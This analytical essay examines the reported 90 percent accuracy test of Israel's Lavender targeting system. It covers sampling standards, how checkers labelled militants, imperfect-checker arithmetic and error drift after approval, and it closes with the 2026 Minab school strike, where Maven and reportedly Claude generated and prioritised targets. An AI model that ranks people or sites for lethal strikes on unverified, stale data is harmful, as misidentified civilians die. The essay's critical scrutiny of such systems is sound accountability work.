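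| True share correct | Wrong people on a list of 37,000 | Chance that the list passes |
|---|---|---|
| 92 percent | 2,960 | 91 percent |
| 90 percent | 3,700 | 55 percent |
| 88 percent | 4,440 | 16 percent |
| 85 percent | 5,550 | under 1 percent |

This test would catch a very bad list nearly every time, but a list with 4,440 people wrongly included would pass about one time in six.

The American military has used much stricter plans. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Double Sampling Plan* (1991) is designed to reject, with 90 percent confidence, any lot in which 10 percent or more of the items are defective. For a lot of 35,001 to 100,000 items, the inspector checks 46, accepting the lot if none are defective and rejecting it if six or more are. If one to five are defective, he checks another 46 and accepts the lot only if the two samples together contain five or fewer defective items.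 A list of 37,000 names with one in ten wrong would fail this inspection about nine times in ten.

### Whether people on a list are like bullets in a lot

The comparison between a target list and a batch of goods has some merit. Both can be too large to check in full with reasonable effort, and ISO says that its standard also applies to records and administrative procedures. An inspector can sensibly judge whether an office keeps its files properly by reading a sample of them.

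However, ISO intends the method for a continuing series of lots from one producer using one process, and wants inspectors to treat different processes separately. Bullets from one machine tend to fail for the same reasons, but the people on Lavender's list were reportedly there because of phones, names, contacts and habits, each of which can mislead differently. Unit 8200 was also still adjusting the software in those weeks, and an inspector would normally treat an altered process as a new one.

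Under the U.S. Department of Defense's newer standard, *MIL-STD-1916*, inspectors on a continuous production line start by checking every unit. They may switch to sampling only after a set number of consecutive units have had no defects, and only while the units have the same configuration and come from a stable process. If they then find one defective unit in a sample, they go back to checking every unit. Under that rule, the army's officers would have had to go back to reading every file after the first wrong nomination in the army's sample.

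Sampling bullets makes sense partly because the test destroys the bullet. Reading a file doesn't destroy it, so the only reasons to sample files are to save time and money. A buyer can also replace a bad lot of bullets, but an army cannot undo a strike.

Even for goods, buyers don't rely on samples when a defect could be dangerous. The U.S. Department of Defense's rocket specification *MIL-W-60425 (MU)* requires inspectors to examine every item for critical defects and lets them sample only for major and minor ones. Its optional limits for individual defects are 0.40 percent for major ones and 0.65 percent for minor ones. Another of the department's specifications, *MIL-PRF-11264F*, defines a critical defect as one likely to make a product unsafe for the people who use, maintain or depend on it, or to stop a major item from doing its job. A man on a target list is not a user of the list,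 so the definition doesn't literally cover him. But if the department won't rely on a sample when a faulty part could injure its own soldiers, it is hard to see why a sample should be enough when an error could kill the wrong man.

The best reply to this is that an analyst may need hours to investigate a person, while an inspector may be able to check a rocket part in seconds. That is a real difficulty, though an army can also deal with it by nominating fewer people.

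In a factory, the producer and the buyer also bear their own risks and have agreed on the odds. But the unit that produces a target list and the commanders who use it belong to the same army. Rejecting a good list loses the army time and puts its own side's soldiers and civilians at greater risk, while the harm from accepting a bad one falls mostly on people wrongly listed and their families, who never agreed to the risk.

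### Choosing an acceptable error rate

Statistics can't settle whether 10 percent is too many. If the law allows an army to accept any such rate, someone has to choose it, and the industrial standards contain some useful advice on how. The most basic is to set the rate before seeing the result, since a commander who is short of targets will be tempted to accept whatever figure he gets.

In acceptance sampling, the buyer decides how bad a lot must be before he insists on protection against accepting it. In an army, the nearest equivalent to the buyer is the senior commander who will answer for the strikes, advised by lawyers, rather than the unit that built the model. A government or legislature could also reasonably keep the decision, because the people who bear most of the risk have no say in the army.

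The rule should also state whether a list passes when the sample is inconclusive. NIST gives an example in which 13 percent of a sample of 200 items are defective. Chance could produce that result even if only 10 percent of the whole lot were defective, so a buyer who rejects lots only on strong evidence would have to accept this one. An army could instead approve a list only when the sample gives strong evidence that it meets the standard. To show with 95 percent confidence that at least 90 percent of a list is correct, about 279 of 300 sampled files would have to be correct. With 270, the true figure is roughly as likely to be below 90 percent as above it.

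A sample of several hundred could not show that a list met a much stricter standard. According to Quality Digest's *Accept-on-Zero Sampling Plans*, the US Defense Department has been willing to accept goods with between 1 and 100 defects per million, depending on how important the characteristic is. At 100 per million, a list of 37,000 people would include about four by mistake. If the checkers read 300 files and found no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as 1 percent, or 370 people. To show that it was below one in a thousand, they would have to read about 3,000 files without finding a mistake.

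### The comparison with human analysts

Analysts make mistakes too, so defenders of the approval can fairly argue that an army should compare a model with them and not with perfection. B. made a version of this argument when he said that he trusted the machine more than a grieving soldier. But the reported account of the test gives no error rate for the analysts whose work Lavender replaced, so the 90 percent can't be compared with their accuracy. An investigator should ask the IDF whether it ever measured their error rate.

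A fair comparison would give analysts and the model the same cases and judge both against the same, better evidence. Analysts' record in earlier wars can't substitute for this, because they were then dealing with a few dozen senior men whom the army already knew a good deal about. They might do much worse with junior operatives whom nobody had tracked, especially in a hurry. Opinio Juris calculates from the IDF's published figures that Israel was attacking about 36 targets an hour in the first 100 hours of its air campaign, and guesses that about ten military lawyers were on duty to advise on them at any one time. People working at that speed may well be less accurate than the software.

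Even if analysts and the model were equally accurate, the model would do more harm because it produces more names. At a 10 percent error rate, analysts who approve 50 names make five mistakes, while Lavender's peak list of 37,000 names would contain 3,700. A slow process limits how many people an army can wrongly kill. A model's mistakes also tend to repeat. If it misreads a phone that has changed hands, it is likely to make the same mistake about everyone whose phone has changed hands.

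### The other people in the house

The harm from a wrong nomination also depends on how many other people die in the strike. Two of Abraham's sources said that in the first weeks of the war the army allowed officers to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for every junior operative whom Lavender marked. They said that on several occasions it allowed officers to kill more than 100 civilians in a strike on a battalion or brigade commander. B. said that in the first week officers attacked almost without considering bystanders. According to him, the limit for junior operatives then dropped to five, which made it hard to bomb a man at home with his family, and the army later raised it again. Three sources said that the army attacked junior operatives only with unguided bombs, which brought down whole houses.

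Kingsley also found that the army began to permit strikes expected to harm up to 20 civilians when the target was a relatively low-ranking member of Hamas. His report cites the London monitoring group Airwars, which documented 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people. The military denied the newspaper's allegations, according to the Israeli outlet Ynet. RUSI notes that American forces also had a fixed limit in Iraq and Afghanistan, called the "non-combatant casualty cut-off value". But it says there is a wide gap between what Western militaries tolerate and what the IDF tolerates.

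A limit of 15 civilian deaths for each target allows more than 15 for each militant, because some of the targets aren't militants. Imagine 100 strikes, each of which kills the man it is aimed at and 15 civilians around him. If 90 of the men are militants, the army has killed 1,510 civilians, or about 17 for each militant. If the names come from near the cut-off, where 72 percent are correct in the earlier example, it has killed 1,528 civilians and 72 militants, or about 21 for each. An officer approving those strikes may believe he is accepting 15 civilian deaths per militant when he is accepting about 21. Many strikes would kill fewer people than the limit allows, but there would still be more civilian deaths per militant than it appeared.

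The limit is also no more reliable than the army's estimate of who is in the building. The Forward's *IDF loosened rules of engagement after Oct. 7* reports that, according to the Times investigation, the military relied on contested methods to assess the risk to civilians.

An army that wanted to accept no more than 15 civilian deaths per militant would need lower limits for less certain targets. With the figures above, it could allow about 13 bystanders per strike for the list as a whole but only ten for the names near the cut-off. Abraham's sources described a single limit for all suspected junior militants, whatever their rank, importance or age, and so presumably whatever their score.

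## How the checkers decided who was a militant

To find that 90 percent of a sample was correct, the checkers had to decide, file by file, whether each person was a militant. The answer they treated as true is the reference label. They had to work it out from intelligence, and they could get it wrong too, because nobody can see from a photograph or a list of phone calls that a man belongs to Hamas's military wing. Reference labels are easier to get for software that looks for tanks in photographs, since a person can look at the same photographs and count the tanks.

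### Where the answers could have come from

Abraham's sources said that intelligence personnel checked the sample "manually", but that description does not make clear what they compared the nominations with. They probably used intelligence the army already held, such as intercepted calls and informants' reports. A checker might have found years of reporting on a battalion commander, but little more than some phone records on a junior man whom Israel had not tracked before the war.

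If the file didn't settle whether someone was a militant, the checker needed an analyst's opinion, perhaps his own. An experienced analyst can notice things a newcomer would miss, but another analyst might reach a different conclusion from the same file.

Captured membership records are better evidence, because the armed groups kept them for their own use. +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* reports that in May 2025 Israeli military intelligence had a database of 47,653 people it considered active in the groups' military wings, 34,973 of them in Hamas and 12,702 in Islamic Jihad (a few were in both). Intelligence sources said the names came from the groups' internal documents, which the journalists could not verify. The army probably had few such documents when it tested Lavender, because it reportedly approved the system before its brigades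 entered Gaza. It has them now, so an investigator could ask it to count how many people in the October sample are on the list.

Interrogators can also ask prisoners to name members of their units. A prisoner may know, but he may also lie to protect a friend, settle a quarrel or get out sooner. Detention by itself is also weak evidence that a prisoner is a fighter. L'Orient Today, summarizing an investigation by the Guardian, reports that the military's own database listed only about a quarter of Gaza detainees as fighters.

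### Marking the model with its own evidence

The man who bought a second-hand phone from a militant gets a high score from the model because the army's records link the phone to other militants. A checker opens his file, finds the same links and marks the nomination correct. The checker's decision matches the model's score only because both are based on the same misleading record.

Such a check can catch software that attaches one man's calls to another man's name, and it shows whether the model reaches the conclusions an analyst would reach from the same material. But it tests only consistency, so it can't reveal that the material is wrong.

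In *Success Without Measure*, Devereaux (2026) describes a similar problem, which she calls "endogenous validation", in software that scores historical texts to measure the psychology of people in the past. She argues that the steps that make texts scoreable also limit the evidence scholars use to judge the scores. Similarly, an army that reduces people to phone records and then checks its judgments against phone records leaves out most of the evidence that could prove it wrong.

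This overlap is likely, given that the IDF describes its tools as relying on intelligence that analysts have already "gathered, assessed, and categorized". If an analyst had assigned a phone number to the wrong man, both the model and a checker who consulted the same records would repeat the mistake. Even captured documents may not be an independent test, because the model may already have used them. Three people familiar with Lavender told the Washington Post that being named in Hamas files could raise a person's score (Dwoskin, 2024, *Israel Built An 'AI Factory' For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza*).

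The list of known militants from which the model learned may have had similar faults. Colonel Yoav said in his lecture that the military had already incriminated the people on it, but Human Rights Watch (2024) describes them more loosely as people whom the military suspected of affiliation with a militant group. It believes the tool in the lecture was either Lavender or something built on the same technology, and argues that the method depends largely on "unsubstantiated guesswork" because the army would not have confirmed much of the data. This is too harsh, since software can learn a great deal from an incomplete list. A good independent test would show whether it had, but a test that reuses the original suspicions can't.

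### Three meanings of belonging to Hamas

What the sample measured, in Abraham's account, was a person's "affiliation with Hamas". Hamas also governed Gaza, so its affiliates could include a police officer or a ministry clerk. Membership of the military wing is a narrower category, and having a combat role is narrower still, though some people fight without being members of anything. Affiliation with Hamas would not meet the standard in the IDF's official procedure, which is membership of an armed group or direct participation in hostilities. (Exactly whom the law allows an army to attack is a separate question.)

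An invented sample of 300 files shows how much the choice matters:

| Person in the file | Files |
|---|---|
| Fighter in the military wing | 180 |
| Member of the wing without a combat role | 45 |
| Police officer, ministry employee, unpaid helper or former member | 45 |
| Nobody connected with Hamas | 30 |

If the checkers were looking for affiliation, 270 files are correct (90 percent). If they were looking for members of the military wing, 225 are correct (75 percent), and if they were looking for fighters, 180 are correct (60 percent). The checkers could report any of these figures without making a mistake.

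One of Abraham's sources, who was critical of Lavender's accuracy, called affiliation with Hamas "a vague boundary". He asked whether it included people who help Hamas without a salary, or former members. A checker would have needed an answer to both questions, because a former member's old calls and contacts may still be on file.

A vague definition also allows an army to lengthen its list without appearing to lower its accuracy. If it lowers the cut-off score and keeps the definition, more of the nominations will be wrong, and a new sample should show it. If it broadens the definition, a civil defense worker who used to count as a mistake now counts as a correct nomination. In the invented sample, switching from membership of the wing to affiliation raises the accuracy from 75 to 90 percent without changing any names. The army apparently did broaden its definition at times, which is how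 B. explained the police officers and civil defense personnel on the list. Emelie Andersin, a doctoral researcher at Leiden University, argues in *Israel’s Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology*, published by the Lieber Institute, a law of war center at West Point, that this kind of expansion undermines the duty to distinguish civilians from fighters. Readers of an accuracy figure therefore need to know which definition was in force on the day of the test.

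Human Rights Watch also sees a danger in how broad Israel's official categories are. In the West Bank, the military has banned Palestinian human rights organizations as "terrorist groups" and detained people for belonging to them. Human Rights Watch says Lavender's output would be biased if it had used such definitions, but doesn't claim that it did.

*Construct Validity in Automated Counterterrorism Analysis* (2025), a paper in the journal Philosophy of Science, concludes that the ways developers turn "terrorism" into something software can detect are hard to justify. It argues that armies should at most use machine learning to find particular individuals already deemed terrorists, not to pick out possible terrorists from a general class. This conclusion applies only partly to Lavender, because the meaning of "terrorist" is disputed, while membership of an armed wing with units and commanders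 is closer to a plain fact. The criticism has more force if the checkers looked for affiliation rather than membership.

### Police officers, brothers and namesakes

Abraham's sources said that Lavender also flagged militants' relatives by mistake because, like police and civil defense workers, they communicated in ways similar to known militants.

A checker can make the same mistake as the model. A militant's brother may call him every day and sleep in the same house. A rescue worker may speak to the police and ministry officials, and hurry toward places that have just been bombed. A checker who knew their jobs and families might quickly see that the model was wrong, but one who had only the pattern of calls would find it suspicious too. The mistake is even harder to catch when the army has merged the records of two men with the same name, because the file will contain strong evidence about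 the other man.

The model may also have learned some of these mistakes from its training data. The source who had worked with Lavender's data science team said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and trained the software on data about employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants, and about civil defense workers. He said that even if one thought these people deserved to be killed, training on their data made the software more likely to pick out civilians by mistake. Software trained on rescue workers' phone use will look for others who use their phones the same way, including people who have never worked for Hamas.

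If the checkers shared the trainers' loose definition of a militant, they would have marked the model correct for flagging a civil defense worker, because the trainers had counted people like him as operatives. But only one source described the training data, and nobody has reported which definition the checkers used. B.'s recollection also suggests that a narrower setting kept many such people off the list, at least for a time.

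### The arithmetic of imperfect checkers

Suppose 250 people in a sample of 300 are militants, so the true accuracy is 83 percent. If the checkers wrongly reject 2 percent of the militants (5 people) and wrongly confirm half of the 50 non-militants (25 people), they count 245 militants and 25 non-militants as correct. They then report an accuracy of 90 percent (270 out of 300).

The calculation also works backwards. If *c* is the share of wrong nominations that the checkers confirm and *r* is the share of right ones that they reject, then:

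true accuracy = (reported accuracy − *c*) ÷ (1 − *c* − *r*)

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. With a reported accuracy of 90 percent, it gives:

| Wrong nominations confirmed | Right nominations rejected | True accuracy | Wrong people on a list of 37,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 percent | 92 percent | 3,020 |
| A quarter | 2 percent | 89 percent | 4,050 |
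| Half | 2 percent | 83 percent | 6,170 |
| Three quarters | 2 percent | 65 percent | 12,870 |
| Half | 5 percent | 89 percent | 4,110 |
| Half | 10 percent | 100 percent | 0 |

Checkers who confirmed nine out of ten wrong nominations would report 90 percent for a list without a single militant on it.

The last two rows support the defenders of the approval. Because most nominations are right, rejecting even a small share of genuine militants lowers the reported accuracy considerably. If the checkers insisted on firm proof about junior men whom the army had never tracked, they may have rejected many real militants, and Lavender may have been more than 90 percent accurate.

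The accuracy figure therefore depends heavily on what the checkers did when they weren't sure. The 90 percent is probably too high if they confirmed a nomination unless something in the file contradicted it, and may be too low if they rejected it unless something independent supported it. Nobody has published the rule for doubtful files, which was probably as important as the size of the sample.

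Checking more files doesn't correct the checkers' errors. If they confirmed half of the wrong nominations and rejected 2 percent of the right ones, the earlier range of 86 to 93 percent for a sample of 300 becomes about 75 to 89 percent, which excludes the reported 90. Checking 3,000 files the same way would narrow the range around 83 percent, but the army would still report 90.

### The dispute inside Israeli intelligence

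Nobody outside the army knows how often the checkers were wrong, but there is some evidence about the intelligence they worked with. The Washington Post obtained documents and interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with the army's systems. It found that senior officers had been arguing since well before 7 October about the quality of intelligence produced with AI and whether anyone was examining it closely enough.

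Two former senior military leaders said an internal audit had found that some Arabic-language tools could not interpret important slang. Two people said an audit of one such tool found it less accurate than a human officer. Hamas operatives often used *batikh*, the Arabic word for watermelon, as code for a bomb, and the software couldn't distinguish this from talk about fruit. A checker who relied on software to interpret an intercepted call could have made the same mistake.

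Another complaint was that reports to senior leaders did not distinguish analysts' findings from those of software. One former senior official doubted that even the people who prepared the reports could tell them apart. This matters for the sample because a checker might have taken a report as confirming a nomination without realizing that it came from another program using the same data. A careful checker could have avoided this mistake, since analysts could look at the information behind a prediction.

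The people best able to produce good reference labels were also becoming scarcer. Three people said that Unit 8200 hired more engineers and cut Arabic specialists under its commander Yossi Sariel, who, according to the Post, wrote the 2021 book on human-machine teams. One of them said 60 percent of the unit worked in engineering and technology by October 2023, double the share a decade earlier.

The army also lowered its standard of proof. Two people said that it had required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to validate a prediction from Lavender, and that it reduced this to one at the start of the war. A soldier said that units sometimes attacked without any corroboration. These rules governed everyday use, and the checkers may not have followed them. But if the checkers followed the wartime rule, one supporting piece of intelligence would have been enough to mark a nomination correct.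 The soldier also said that some colleagues worried that nobody was confirming whether the people Lavender had flagged were still active members.

The military told the Post it was "off the mark" to claim that its use of AI endangered lives. It said that compiling information better made the process more accurate, and that the tools had, if anything, reduced collateral damage. An intelligence official said an officer must sign off on every recommendation. Software that combines scattered records may well help an analyst, but the military gave no measurements to support its claim. It also didn't address the audits or the unlabeled reports in its reply. An officer's signature is a weak safeguard if he can't tell where the information came from.

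The critics' evidence has limits too. The audits they described examined language tools, not Lavender, and former commanders who disliked Sariel's reorganization may have been inclined to think badly of its results. But some of the doubts came from people who favored the technology. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the IDF who thinks Western armies must adopt AI tools, said the tools had transformed the pace of the work but not, in his view, its quality.

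### How to get labels worth trusting

An army should define "militant" in writing before anyone opens a file. The definition should specify how to classify former members, unpaid helpers, police officers and members of the military wing who don't fight, and how recent the evidence must be. Byman and McCabe (2025) make a similar point about terrorism research in *The Difficulty of Coding Terrorism*, since researchers have to decide which incidents to include in their data and how to classify them. The checkers, however, had to classify people who were trying to hide what they did, rather than past events.

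The checkers shouldn't see the model's score. Andersin argues, though not from an experiment, that a misleadingly high score can anchor a commander's judgment, meaning that he starts from the number and adjusts too little. Human Rights Watch points to studies, some in military settings, in which people kept relying on automated output despite contradictory evidence. Even with the scores hidden, checkers will know that the software picked everyone if every file comes from the model's list, so the army should mix in files on people who scored below the cut-off.

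Two people should judge each file without consulting each other. In the example with 250 militants and 50 others, suppose that two checkers have the same error rates and make their mistakes independently. They would disagree about roughly 35 of the 300 files, and the army could see from this that its labels were unreliable. If it counted only the files both confirmed, it would report 84 percent, much closer to the true 83. The army's older rules for its target bank similarly required analysts to confirm their findings with at least two independent sources, according to the Post. But if both checkers read the same misattributed phone record, they will probably agree and both be wrong.

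At least some of the evidence should therefore be new to the model. This conflicts with the advice Unit 8200's commander gave in his book, which was to give the machine as much information, and as much variety, as possible. An army that follows this advice completely has nothing left to test the machine with. It needs to hold back some evidence, such as informants' reports on a few hundred people, or wait for documents captured after training.

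Checkers also need to be able to answer "undetermined", and the army must count those files in the total. If checkers confirm 240 files, reject 30 and leave 30 undetermined, a commander should see an accuracy range of 80 to 90 percent. According to +972 Magazine, Israeli military intelligence already makes a similar distinction in a database that separates operatives whose deaths it considers certain from those it records as "probably dead", and it links each certain death to a specific piece of intelligence.

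The army can measure the checkers' error rates by secretly adding files on people whose status it has established by other means. If it adds 100 people known not to be militants and the checkers confirm 50 as militants, it can correct the reported accuracy for that error rate. The added people have to resemble those the model is likely to misidentify, such as policemen and militants' brothers. If they are obviously innocent, the checkers will seem more accurate than they are.

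None of this would have taken long. The Post reports that vetting one recommended target took between three minutes and five hours. At five hours a file, two people judging 300 files each would need 3,000 hours. The target center had about 300 soldiers working around the clock in the early days of the war, so that is ten hours each. Not all of them would have had the skills to do it, and adding the planted files and those from below the cut-off could double or triple the work, but it would still have taken days rather than months.

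## Why the error rate changes after approval

Even if the checkers had drawn a perfect sample and judged every file correctly, their 90 percent accuracy figure would apply only to one version of Lavender, at one cut-off score, used on the people of Gaza as they lived in the third week of the war. Officers reportedly relied on the figure for weeks afterwards, while the war changed nearly all the conditions it depended on. Engineers call a change in a model's error rate after testing "drift", and it can happen even if nobody changes the software.

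The hypothetical model illustrates how large drift can be. As before, it scores a million people, 30,000 of whom belong to an armed group. It nominates 18,000 members and 1,940 non-members, so about 90 percent of its nominations are correct.

### A lower cut-off

The quickest way to change the error rate is to move the cut-off. Suppose officers lower it until the model finds 80 percent of the members and wrongly flags 0.8 percent of everyone else. The list now has 24,000 members and 7,760 others, so its precision is 76 percent. But the lower cut-off added only 6,000 of those members, along with 5,820 of the others. An officer who has finished the old list and is working through the additions therefore faces an error rate of 49 percent, although the test used to approve the model found 10 percent.

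Something like this may have happened in Gaza, where B. remembered attacking at a lower threshold when targets ran out. He told Abraham that superiors "really shouted at us" for more targets and that officers got through the ones they had very quickly. Another officer, C., said by contrast that the targets never ended and that there were always "another 36,000 waiting". The two may have been describing different weeks, or different thresholds, since the army could lengthen the list by lowering the threshold.

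Neither officer said what the thresholds were. Abraham doesn't report that anyone drew a new sample after the army lowered them, and without one the army could not have known how accurate the extra names were.

### Fewer members left to find

As an army wins a war against an armed group, the base rate of membership falls. In a population of a million with only 15,000 members, the model finds 9,000 of them and wrongly flags 1,970 other people. Precision falls from 90 to 82 percent, although the model distinguishes members from non-members as well as before.

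That calculation assumes that the missing 15,000 are dead, captured or otherwise out of the data. If they have quit instead, their old calls and contacts are still on file, and the model may go on flagging 60 percent of them. It would then nominate 9,000 current members, 9,000 former ones and 1,940 people who never belonged, and only 45 percent of the list would be right. The list would be as long as before, so its length would not reveal the error. A soldier told the Washington Post that some colleagues worried about this.

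The base rate can rise too. One of Abraham's sources said that by the time Israeli brigades entered Gaza there were fewer uninvolved people in the north, which he seems to have regarded as a reason for tracking everyone on the list. His reasoning had some merit. If there are two districts like the invented one, and half of the civilians in the first flee to the second while the fighters stay put, precision rises to 95 percent in the first district. It drops to 86 percent in the second, because the model now wrongly flags more civilians there. Combined precision stays at 90 percent, so a commander who looked only at the total would miss both changes.

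### A wider definition

When an army widens its definition of a militant, as B. said the Israeli army did at times, accuracy measured under the old definition no longer shows how often the model is right under the new one. A., an officer in a target operations room, described a rule covering anyone who had worn a Hamas uniform "in the past year or two". That rule would include a man who left the group 18 months earlier, but the checkers might not have counted him as an operative when they reviewed the sample.

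Suppose engineers add 20,000 police officers, rescue workers and ministry employees to the definition and retrain the invented model, which then finds 60 percent of them and adds these 12,000 people to the list. The model's precision falls to 56 percent under the old definition but rises to 94 percent under the new one. An army that repeated its test with the new definition would conclude that the model had improved.

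### Phones and addresses

A phone number that belonged to a militant on the day of the test may belong to his brother a month later. B. attributed most of Lavender's mistakes to phones that militants had passed on. Another source said the problem would grow because Palestinians "change phones all the time" in war. They lose touch with their families, lose the phone, or give it to a friend or a wife, and no automatic system can always tell who holds which number.

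If 2 percent of the phones behind a list changed hands each week, 18 percent of them would be with somebody else after ten weeks. A list that was 90 percent right at the start would be about 74 percent right by then, unless someone updated it. (The 2 percent is invented, and nobody has published a real rate.)

Displacement lowers precision in a different way, by making innocent people look suspicious. The Unit 8200 commander's book lists frequent changes of phone and address as signs that can raise a person's score. These may be useful clues in peacetime. But on 13 October 2023, about a week before the reported approval, Israel told everyone in northern Gaza to move south, and most of the territory's people had to move at least once during the war. A sign that used to separate militants from their neighbors then applied to nearly everybody. If this doubled the share of non-members whom the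 invented model flags, from 0.2 to 0.4 percent, precision would again fall to 82 percent.

Lavender may not have used these signs, or engineers could have noticed the problem and given them less weight. A model that compared people's behavior with that of their neighbors in the same week would also be less affected by the evacuation than one with fixed rules. But the army would have needed to test for this after the population moved. If the October checkers scored people on data from before the evacuation, their test could not have shown how the model performed afterward.

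### Militants who change their habits

The error rate can change after approval because an enemy responds to being found. A militant who suspects that his phone gives him away can stop using it. The model then stops nominating him, but all its wrong nominations remain. If half of the 18,000 members on the hypothetical list did this, precision would fall to 82 percent. A militant who switched phones more often might instead look more suspicious, if the software treats frequent switching as a sign of militancy. He could also deliberately give his phone to someone else, which would put that person in danger.

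The Unit 8200 commander had published his examples in English two years before the war, so anyone in Hamas could have read them. Abraham's sources did not say whether militants changed their behavior because of Lavender, and B. did not say whether those who gave away their phones meant to mislead anyone.

Software that recognizes objects provides clearer evidence of adaptation. In a report on Ukrainian drone makers, Air Force Times quotes Matviyuk as saying that automatic targeting catches less than half of the targets because they are camouflaged. It also reports Pentagon data, published in 2024, on Maven, the American military's AI system for processing intelligence. Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time overall, but less than 30 percent of the time in conditions such as bad weather. An army that tested it only on clear days would have approved a system that was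 wrong more than 70 percent of the time in those conditions. Finding a tank in an image is a very different task from deciding whether a man is a militant, so these percentages can't be used to estimate Lavender's accuracy.

Changes like these can happen at the same time, and their effects add up quickly in the invented population:

| Change since the test | Members nominated | Others nominated | Precision |
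|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18,000 | 1,940 | 90 percent |
| Half the members gone | 9,000 | 1,970 | 82 percent |
| Twice the rate of wrong flags | 18,000 | 3,880 | 82 percent |
| Lower cut-off | 24,000 | 7,760 | 76 percent |
| Lower cut-off and half the members gone | 12,000 | 7,880 | 60 percent |
| All three changes | 12,000 | 15,760 | 43 percent |

### A model that learns from its own list

Engineers often retrain a model on newer data, which is a sensible response to many of these problems. Retraining becomes dangerous when the new data includes the model's earlier nominations. If the army strikes a man the model nominated and records him as a dead militant, his record becomes a training example of a militant. If he was actually a rescue worker, the retrained model is slightly more likely to nominate other rescue workers.

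The same thing can happen through contacts, even if nobody retrains the model. If the 1,940 people wrongly on the hypothetical list go into the database as known militants, everyone who calls them will be recorded as a contact of a known militant. If each of them has 50 contacts, the scores of up to 97,000 people could rise.

The data collected after approval also doesn't correct the model's misses. Analysts investigate the people it nominates, so the new data is full of militants who resemble those it could already identify. A repeat test might not reveal the problem either, because checkers who consult a database containing the old nominations will find that its records match the model's output.

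No one has reported that the army retrained Lavender on its own nominations, but an investigator has reason to ask whether it did. The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 was refining the software in the first weeks of the war. The unit's commander had also predicted in a book that such a machine would eventually find telling characteristics on its own instead of relying on the ones people had chosen.

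### From a name to a house

The 90 percent accuracy figure covered only the identification of targets. To kill a target at home, officers also had to know where he lived and whether he was there. Abraham's sources said that surveillance systems could automatically link almost everyone in Gaza to a family house, and that several programs, including "Where's Daddy?", then tracked people and sent an alert when they got home. One source described "broad hunting", in which officers copied names from the target system's lists into the tracker and waited to see whom they could kill.

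Suppose 90 percent of the men on the list are militants and the tracker gives the right location 90 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, 81 percent of strikes (0.9 × 0.9) hit the right man in the right house. Out of 100 strikes, nine would destroy the house of a militant who wasn't there, nine would kill the wrong man in his own home, and one would have both the wrong man and the wrong location. A third stage that was also 90 percent reliable would lower the share of correct strikes to 73 percent.

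The errors may not be independent, since a phone in the wrong hands can lead to both the wrong man and the wrong house. If all the location errors fell on men who were on the list by mistake, 90 strikes in 100 would still be right. If none did, the figure would be 80. So 81 is close to the worst case, but the calculation also assumes that the tracker is 90 percent reliable, and Abraham's sources gave no figure for its reliability.

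Abraham reports that the army, which usually struck at night, sometimes hit a house when the targeted man was not inside, because officers had not verified the information in real time. B. said that in the first week officers couldn't really tell who was at home, and that the air force would come at 5 a.m. and bomb all the houses his unit had marked. If the alert had come the evening before, the man had several hours to leave.

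Displacement also affects this stage. A family's registered house may be empty after an evacuation, or other families may be sheltering in it. The link between a man and his home was therefore likely to become less reliable as the war went on, whether or not Lavender got worse.

### Minab, and a record that nobody corrected

A record can also become wrong if it isn't updated when the world changes. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. The fullest account is a Bloomberg investigation, which the Los Angeles Times published as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). It reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults killed.

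The school building had once been part of a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images found that a wall separating the school from the base went up between 2013 and 2016, according to *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). Bloomberg reports that by 2018 commercial images showed brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings. An American analyst noted changes at the site in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Analysts reviewed the building again in later years, but no one corrected the main record, according to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*. Seven years after the first note, the database still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

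Planners entered the site into Maven with many other possible targets, and Maven recommended it among the targets for the first day. Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation told Bloomberg that Maven cut hours of work on target lists to several minutes. They also said that some officers at Central Command, which ran the attack, expected the software to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there was no evidence its software was to blame.

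No report shows that the Pentagon approved these targets based on a checked sample, or that AI chose the school. War on the Rocks, an American defense publication, says that Central Command used Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, through Maven to generate and prioritize roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The software may therefore have moved the school up or down the list. But The New Indian Express points out that the wrong classification came from an old human record, and that people then reviewed the target at several stages. The reviewers all seem to have started from the same classification, so their reviews added much less protection than one would expect from the number of stages.

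CNN's sources, cited in Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*, said that the Pentagon's targeting systems carried warnings that some Iranian records were out of date, and that senior commanders approved strikes anyway. Two of the sources said the reason was "expediency". Aydogan (2026), in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, reports that much of the intelligence for the opening targets was more than ten years old. Analysts had updated the records of mobile and more threatening targets first. That was a reasonable way to spend scarce time, since a missile launcher can move overnight, but the use of a fixed building can also change, for example when it becomes a school.

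The accounts don't fully agree. Officials cited by Bloomberg described people who were confident in the classification and trusted the software to catch mistakes, while those cited by CNN described commanders who passed over explicit warnings. Both could be true of different people, or the warnings may have covered so many records that no one connected them with this one. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* cites a New York Times report that targeting officials used satellite images about seven years old, which did not show the school. Images from around 2019 ought to have shown the soccer pitch, so either the images were older than that or nobody recognized what was in them.

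The official findings are incomplete. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible for the strike, and that officers had created the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the US had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target and that there were reasonable grounds to call the strike a war crime. A White House spokeswoman said the UN Human Rights Council, the body behind the mission, had "accomplished nothing for human rights", according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

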